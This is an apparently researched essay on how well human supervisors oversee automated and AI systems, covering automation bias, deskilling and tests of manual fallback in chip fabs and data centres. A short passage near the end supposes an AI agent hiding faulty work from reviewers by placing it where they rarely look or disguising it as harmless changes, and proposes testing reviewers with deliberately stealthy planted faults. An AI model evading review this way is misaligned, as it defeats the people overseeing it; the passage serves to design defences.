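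How readily a reviewer should flag a change depends on what mistakes cost. If a ruined batch costs 500 times as much as an unnecessary check, she should flag any change whose odds of being bad are higher than 1 to 500. Before she looks at a change, those odds are about 1 to 1,000, so evidence that doubles them is enough. If the software improves until only one change in 10,000 is bad, she needs evidence that raises the odds twentyfold. A sensible reviewer therefore flags fewer changes as the machine improves, and misses a larger share of the remaining errors.

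Boredom makes this worse. If she reviews 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 is bad, she sees a bad one about once every 20 working days. If one in 10,000 is bad, she sees one about every 200 working days, and because she catches only 60% of them, she could work for well over a year between catches. In 2005 the vision researchers Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

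Her employer may not notice the decline. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers detect. If the software proposes twice as many changes, the number of bad ones might rise from 10 to 20. An engineer who then has half the time for each change, and catches 30% of the bad ones instead of 60%, still finds six. The monthly report shows the same number of errors caught, but 14 bad changes have reached the wafers instead of four.

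### Experiments on automation bias

Much of the research on why supervisors miss errors concerns automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an early and influential experiment. Students performed a simple simulated flight task, watching gauges and responding to events. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

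Psychologists call a missed event an omission error and a wrongly followed recommendation a commission error. A fab engineer makes an omission error if she overlooks a clogging gas line because no alarm has sounded, and a commission error if she approves a bad deposition time because the software proposed it. The students weren't pilots and nobody's life was at risk, so the percentages are weak evidence about professionals.

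Doctors did considerably better in one careful experiment. Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to judge from MRI scans and medical histories whether each of 200 knees had a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Every clinician read all 200 cases twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers randomized which reading came first. Before the clinicians started, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes, explained its confidence scores and warned them not to depend on it completely.

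Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. In 833 of the 8,000 assisted readings, clinicians replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one. In 132, they replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. These made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that clinicians still made with the AI's help.

The published breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how well the clinicians supervised the AI. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and clinicians still gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those. When the AI was right, clinicians gave a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. But when the AI was wrong about a case that a clinician had diagnosed correctly alone, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

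The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. Organisations may therefore learn very little by asking supervisors whether they trust a machine too much. The clinicians spent an average of 9.4 seconds on each case with the AI, compared with 14 without it. Their overall accuracy did not fall, but they had less time to notice the AI's mistakes.

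HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports an experiment in which people mostly followed a biased AI instead of correcting it. The 528 American participants screened equally qualified white and non-white applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose both groups equally often. When the AI moderately favoured either group, so did they. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its suggestions.

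A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), had a more complicated result. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

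A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The warning had no measurable effect on how much people relied on the generic AI, and participants were equally likely to follow either one.

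Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

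The AI's advice had only a weak influence on each choice, but it still changed the overall pattern. People working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The professionals thus missed some of the benefit of good advice without filtering out the bias in bad advice.

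In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness. In terms of the four conditions, they had the power to override the AI and had been warned about it, but they lacked a strong enough reason to act on the warning. They also asked for better guidance on when to override. The setting was artificial because employers don't hire accountants for five-minute adding tasks, but people would probably give their employer's interests at least as much priority in a real job.

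### Whether people and AI do better together

Adding a human supervisor could make decisions worse if the supervisor sometimes accepts bad advice and sometimes rejects good advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

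On average across the experiments, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

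| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a real hotel review from a fake one can't tell when the AI is wrong either. The knee experiment fits this explanation. Clinicians alone were right in 87% of cases and the AI alone in about 91%, close enough for each to correct the other's mistakes. Together they were right in 96% of cases.

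The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and machines lost accuracy when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or rejecting a machine's output. Combinations seemed to perform better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance.

These results are limited as evidence about safety because they measure average performance, which counts every mistake the same, whereas a supervisor may be there to prevent a few very costly ones. In the earlier example, the software alone is right 99.9% of the time. If every false alarm blocks a sound change, adding the fab engineer lowers that to about 98%. But if a ruined batch costs as much as 500 blocked changes, the software's ten errors cost as much as 5,000 blocked changes. With the engineer,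 four missed errors and 200 false alarms cost as much as 2,200, so she cuts the losses by more than half, before counting her salary.

Later work also suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, had no practice and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants were given that information.

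When people received feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates are uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can check over time whether they should trust the AI.

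None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between them could explain this. The findings are also not entirely consistent. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an algorithm and an explanation of how it worked.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a health care meta-analysis of 52 studies, by Liu and colleagues, with similar findings to the broader meta-analysis. The paper reports that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

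### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that requiring a human supervisor can do harm even when the supervisor tries hard. Green observes that governments use the promise of a human check to justify algorithms that would otherwise be too risky or unfair to use, but research indicates that people can't reliably perform this check. The requirement therefore reassures the public and helps a system into use without fixing its flaws. It also lets the agency that bought the system blame the clerk who was supposed to catch the mistake.

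Sterz and colleagues strengthen his case by noting that organisations often buy AI because they consider human judgement inadequate, and then appoint the same people to supervise it.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and show by experiment that the planned form of oversight worked. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal. Under the same rule, a company that wanted to use risky recipe software in a fab would first have to show how many bad changes its engineers catch, rather than only that an engineer signs every change.

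Green's evidence supports testing oversight more strongly than it supports giving it up. People do sometimes stop machines from doing harm. The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over when their self-driving cars got into danger, and child welfare workers in Britain who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Both groups could see something the machine had missed or misjudged, such as road conditions or a family's circumstances. If a legislature abolished a human check without adopting Green's tests, agencies could keep using the same algorithms with even less restraint. The magazine proposes keeping the oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act and making organisations test whether their supervisors can meet it.

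A separate problem is that human supervisors can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

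A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen and why such cases are rarely simple. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a dark road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. It had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer drove, and reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

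The employee had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

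The safety driver in Tempe doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had a steering wheel and a brake and broke the rules by using her phone. But Uber had given her the job of spending hours alone watching a machine that nearly always works, which people are known to do badly. The law punished her for not paying attention, but didn't punish Uber for designing the job that way. Sterz and colleagues use almost the same example for their third condition. They write that oversight is ineffective if supervising self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming.

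An experiment with a simulated drone crash suggests that supervisors notice when they have no real control. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. If a company makes an engineer formally responsible for every recipe change but gives her no real option to refuse, she may stop feeling responsible long before anything goes wrong.

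### What helps supervisors

**Training.** People who encounter a system's mistakes during training can get better at recognising them later, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. A single briefing doesn't seem to be enough, since the clinicians in the knee experiment had seen examples of wrong diagnoses and still followed other wrong ones. Regular practice on known errors may work better. Airports do this by inserting images of guns and knives into the X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners straight afterwards whether they spotted them. Screeners then see threats more often, and the airport can measure how many each person misses. A fab could insert bad recipe proposals in the same way, as long as none could reach a machine.

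Designers often try to help supervisors by having the AI explain itself, but the results have been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the joint performance of humans and AI. In a randomised experiment reported by Miliard in *JAMA research*, hospital clinicians in more than a dozen American states diagnosed patients with help from AI that was sometimes systematically biased. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on did not meaningfully protect them from its bias.

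**Withholding doubtful advice.** In the knee experiment, AI advice did more harm than good when the AI was unsure. The researchers calculated that hiding its diagnosis in those cases would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. No clinician worked under this rule; the researchers simulated it by combining each clinician's results from the two rounds. They had also derived the rule from the same results, which tends to make a rule look more effective than it is. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since developed the idea by having a second model decide which predictions to withhold. They are concerned that medical AI can be less accurate for some groups of patients, and that clinicians who rely on it would repeat its errors.

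A related method gives the supervisor a short list instead of a single answer. The software calculates a set of options that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one option, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate than people who could choose any option. People make only the difficult decisions instead of checking every one, but nobody checks the cases in which the set's only option is wrong.

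People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the facts that support it. Two remedies are to have them form their own opinion before they see the answer, or to make them think for a while before they decide. Sterz and colleagues report that forced thinking partly counters the effect, though people like systems that require it less. The evidence doesn't settle whether people should judge before they see the answer. In the health-care meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed its finished work to the other.

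**Workload.** The best evidence on time pressure comes from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Naito cites research showing that they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. The examiners were doing their normal jobs, which makes the finding more convincing than most laboratory results.

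Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the amount to review grows exponentially. Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year and review capacity otherwise stays the same. Slowing the growth of the load has a much larger effect, so Naito proposes capping the amount of material that may enter review. The calculation is sound, but nobody has yet tried the cap.

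Letting reviewers choose where to look may also help. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how participants experienced the work but did not measure how many errors each method caught.

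**Incentives.** Supervisors who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only overrides require a written report, it is easiest to agree with the machine. A company could remove this incentive by sometimes asking for reasons for approvals too. After the discrimination experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and setting clear guidelines for overriding AI.

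### From clinics and offices to fabs and AI laboratories

None of these experiments involved fab engineers who approve recipe changes or researchers who review the work of AI agents. Some of the findings should still apply, because they concern human attention more than medicine or hiring. People overlook rare errors whether they are inspecting luggage or sensor charts, and they check less thoroughly when they have less time.

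The effect of adding a person is harder to generalise, because it depends on whether the person is better at the task than the machine. Software that uses thousands of past measurements to adjust a deposition time by half a second probably estimates the right time better than an engineer would. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, an engineer who overrode it on instinct would usually make the film's thickness less accurate. Engineers would be more useful for catching problems the software wasn't built to detect, such as a clogging gas line. The experiments therefore support having engineers check for such problems rather than approve every adjustment.

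In AI laboratories, how researchers' skill compares with the AI's changes with every new model. A researcher who can judge an agent's experiments today because she would have designed better ones may be in the same position as the hotel-review checkers next year. Her supervision would then get worse even if her effort and the rules stayed the same.

The feedback supervisors get on their decisions varies as much within the chip and AI industries as between them. A chip engineer can learn when to trust the software on film thickness, but she may never trace a fault in a finished chip to the proposal she approved. A programmer who reviews an agent's code quickly learns whether it runs, but a supervisor could take a year to find out whether an agent was right to abandon a line of research, or may never find out.

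The pressure that Gaudeul and colleagues found in personnel departments probably also exists in fabs, where anyone who asks for more test wafers holds up production. Reviewers at an AI company racing its competitors are in a similar position. But unlike a patent office, which can't choose how many applications arrive, the company decides how many agents to run. It could therefore limit their output to what its staff can review, though this would slow its research.

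The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments described here tested software that deliberately hid its mistakes. The mistakes were all accidents or the result of a fixed bias. An AI agent trying to get something past its reviewers could put it where they rarely look, or make it resemble the thousands of harmless changes they had already approved. In signal detection terms, this would lower their d′. Catch rates from clinics would then be too optimistic, possibly by a lot.

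A company could plant two sets of faults in the work its reviewers check, one of ordinary mistakes and one written by a model told to avoid detection, and compare how often reviewers catch each kind. It would have to run the test for months with very few planted faults, because reviewers who expect one every hour are more alert than in their normal work.

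## Whether supervisors keep the skill to take over

A fab engineer who spots a bad recipe proposal only has to reject it. If the software that makes the proposals breaks down, she has to work out the deposition time herself, which she may not have done for years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and cockpits. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

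She first argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection, but they usually include watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Supervisors need practice at manual control to take over, but their job no longer provides it. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot, overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Manual control skills fade without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may handle the plant like a beginner. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

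Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over when a controller fails doesn't have that time.

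The automatic controller handles the easy cases, so operators must take over in the unusual ones. These require more skill than average, but automation has reduced the operators' skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that later generations would not have their skills.

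Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and didn't measure how fast skills fade. Losing a skill matters when a machine can fail in a way that a person has to deal with. Some lost skills don't matter. Few railway workers can still tend a locomotive boiler, for example, but diesel trains don't need anyone to do that.

An experienced engineer may forget how to set a deposition time. A new one may never learn, because software already did it when she started. The company may throw away the charts, manuals and switches needed to work by hand. Researchers have measured the first two losses, with mixed results, but the evidence for the third comes from individual cases.

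### Experienced people who forget

Airline pilots are an obvious group to study because autopilots fly most of each flight. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported an experiment in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. The researchers compared existing groups of pilots, so something else about long-haul flying could explain part of the difference.

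In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If fab engineers are similar, they may still remember how to enter a deposition time long after they have lost the habit of working out why a film is too thin.

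Air France Flight 447 is the best-known accident of this kind. In 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The accident fits Bainbridge's account of sudden takeovers, but it is a better example of missing training than of skill loss.

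The most widely discussed evidence on AI concerns doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Because the AI was switched off on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

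The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the difference between the two periods. The comparison was not randomised, and Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible.

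About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

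Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. In that case, the fall might reverse once they stopped relying on AI.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation but can't confirm it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

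| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. But the result is very uncertain: for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the unchanged number of advanced adenomas suggests the Polish doctors may mainly have missed small growths. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

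Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill, the Polish one.

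### Newcomers who never learn

Some writers on medical training distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill someone once had, from never learning the skill, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". For example, a trainee who lets AI make every diagnosis may never learn to diagnose alone. The article offers a framework and no data, but experiments with programmers and students have tested the idea.

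In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where both researchers worked on the study. The widely quoted "17% lower" therefore means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

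The largest gap was in debugging, which a supervisor needs when an agent's code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them how the library worked. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the finding doesn't apply only to beginners, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who just pasted in its code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

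The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial didn't measure what participants would have remembered a month later. It also used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a much older model than those behind today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

Other experiments suggest the effect depends on what the AI does for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A second version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided the harm. In another trial the review describes, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and they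 improved by almost one standard deviation.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI in a study session learned roughly a quarter more than those without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The AI group was more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated its scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who could get AI help cheaply improved less at logic puzzles, but the statistical support was weak.

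AI may also reduce what beginners learn from colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, 12 of whom no longer asked senior staff how to implement something. The juniors still asked about business rules and architecture. Most said they learned less deeply through AI, though nobody tested their skill.

Smith's scenario in Noahpinion, in which too few people can repair farm software when it fails, depends on such skill losses adding up over about ten years. Experiments lasting an hour or a week can't test that forecast. A programmer who learns less about one library today could also catch up later, if the job still requires that knowledge.

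### Organisations that can no longer work by hand

Even skilled staff can't take over if their employer has removed the means. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. It could do this fairly easily because the books and instruments still existed. ASML had a harder time with its 1990s lithography machines because its engineers had to reverse-engineer some components.

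Cyberattacks have tested whether workers can fall back on manual control more realistically than most drills. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely. The utilities sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand and restored power within hours, although their control systems took much longer to recover. A utility whose switches could be operated only by computer, or that no longer had enough crews, would have taken longer to restore power.

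In 2019 an attack on the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro disabled much of its computer network. Some plants kept going with paper and manual controls, and a few retired workers came back to help colleagues who had never worked that way. Organisations can't count on retired workers being available. These cases can't show how often organisations lose the ability to work by hand, because successful fallbacks and spectacular failures attract more attention than ordinary outcomes.

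### What keeps a skill alive

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Aviation has adopted a version of it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The simulator result on recent practice supports this approach. In the Polish study, however, if AI did reduce the doctors' attention, regular work without it was not enough to prevent the fall.

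Working manually to keep up skills can also make the results worse. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about 8 more of every 100 patients when they had AI, so a hospital that switched it off for practice would put some patients at risk of a missed polyp. A fab has an easier choice because its engineers can practise setting deposition times on test wafers that won't be sold.

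Simulators avoid that problem but have others. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions required an accurate and therefore expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She recommended practising general strategies for such faults, and found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence.

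American nuclear power stations pay for their operators to keep practising. They typically rotate five or six crews of control-room operators, and each week one crew trains, much of the time in a replica of the control room. A station with six crews employs 20% more operators than it needs at the controls. Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure how many the training prevents. A chipmaker whose scheduling software fails once a year might reasonably spend less on training.

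Drills with the automation off test whether training has worked, but only if the participants actually work without it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers eventually checked screen recordings. An AI company that told its engineers to fix a planted bug by hand would have to block their access to coding agents, including on their phones.

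Protected trainee posts can teach beginners the job, which drills can't do because they only help people who have already learned it. A company could reserve some real repairs or coding tasks for beginners and let them use AI for explanations but not solutions. This would have added little time in Shen and Tamkin's trial, where people working without AI took only about two minutes longer on average. However, four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. As agents get faster, the time difference will probably grow, and so will the salary a company pays while trainees learn.

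Designers can also make takeovers easier. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, as the software does when it lengthens the deposition time while a gas line clogs. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A fab could set an alarm to go off when the controller moves too far from its usual setting, so that the engineer takes over while the process is only slightly wrong.

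None of the studies described here followed workers for years to see which remedy preserved their ability to take over from AI. The evidence that practice maintains skill is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of practice.

### Testing manual fallback in a fab or data centre

An engineer who is allowed to switch off the recipe software but can't work without it must either accept its proposals or stop production. She will hesitate to stop the line when every minute of downtime is expensive. If she can run the line by hand at half speed, switching the software off costs less, so she can more easily use her authority to do it.

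A credible test would start on an ordinary shift, with whoever was working. Managers would switch off one function, such as the automatic adjustment of deposition times, and leave the safety systems on. They would record how long the engineers took to notice and to bring the film thickness back within its limits, and how many wafers were ruined in the meantime. They would then continue the test long enough to see whether the staff could sustain the work, because a team that copes for two hours may be exhausted after two days.

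The amount of work can matter as much as skill. Suppose 300 machines each need a new setting every hour, and an engineer takes two minutes to calculate and check one. Manual control then requires ten engineers who do nothing else. If the fab has only four on shift, it can run at most 40% of those machines manually.

The results also need a baseline. Good work done with the AI's help is no evidence of skill, because the AI may have done the thinking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes giving doctors occasional cases without AI and comparing their results with earlier cases of similar difficulty. A fab could do the same with faults from its own records. If engineers took three hours to find a clogged gas line in 2026 and nine hours to find a similar one in 2028, the company would know something had changed, even if all of them had passed the annual course.

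Some processes have no manual version, and for those the test has to measure something else:

| Process | Could people run it by hand? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting deposition times | Yes, at lower output | Time to return within limits, wafers ruined |
| Deciding which wafers go next | In part, with many fewer wafers in progress | Finished wafers per day, wafers that waited too long |
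| Finding the cause of low yield | Yes | Time to identify a known fault without AI |
| EUV light source | No | Time to a safe stop and to a working restart |
| Data-centre cooling | In part, if pumps and valves have manual controls | Time until temperatures are stable |
| Distributing computing jobs | Only for a few large jobs | Work lost, time to restart |

An EUV light source fires 10,000 droplets of tin in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react to a signal, so no amount of training would let an engineer aim the laser. Bainbridge held that the response to failures this fast must be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. A lithography machine can stop, so the consequences are usually acceptable.

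Stopping production is still expensive. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's fabs after staff installed software on a new machine. The affected equipment stopped, full recovery took about three days, and the company expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. Its engineers could not do the computers' work themselves, but they could clean the machines and restart them.

Restarting is therefore a manual skill worth testing even where manual operation is impossible. Grid operators already prepare for it. After a complete blackout, most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators rely on a few that can start alone, then reconnect the rest in a careful order. American reliability standards require tests of those few stations at least every three years and regular training for the operators who would direct the restart. A data centre could run a smaller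 test by shutting down one hall, withholding the AI tools its staff normally use for diagnosis, and timing the restart.

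## How a human requirement for AI and chip production could work, and whether it would last

A company can still dismiss staff who are able to restart a data hall by hand. To keep people in AI and chip production, a government could give them the right to approve certain actions, as some decision rules do, or reserve certain work for them, as staffing rules do.

Reserving work for people keeps production dependent on them only while the machines that could replace them don't exist. Suppose a fab owns fifty repair robots that the law forbids it to switch on. Its technicians all have jobs, but the fab could stop needing them within a day if someone broke the law. If nobody had built such robots, the fab would still need its technicians for years after someone broke the law.

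To protect people in this way, the law would have to stop companies from building or owning the machines, not just using them. That might work for a robot that can only service lithography machines. It would be much harder for a general-purpose humanoid, which a company could buy for a warehouse and later move to a fab. If such robots became common, reserving work for humans could lose its value as a safeguard even if employment stayed the same.

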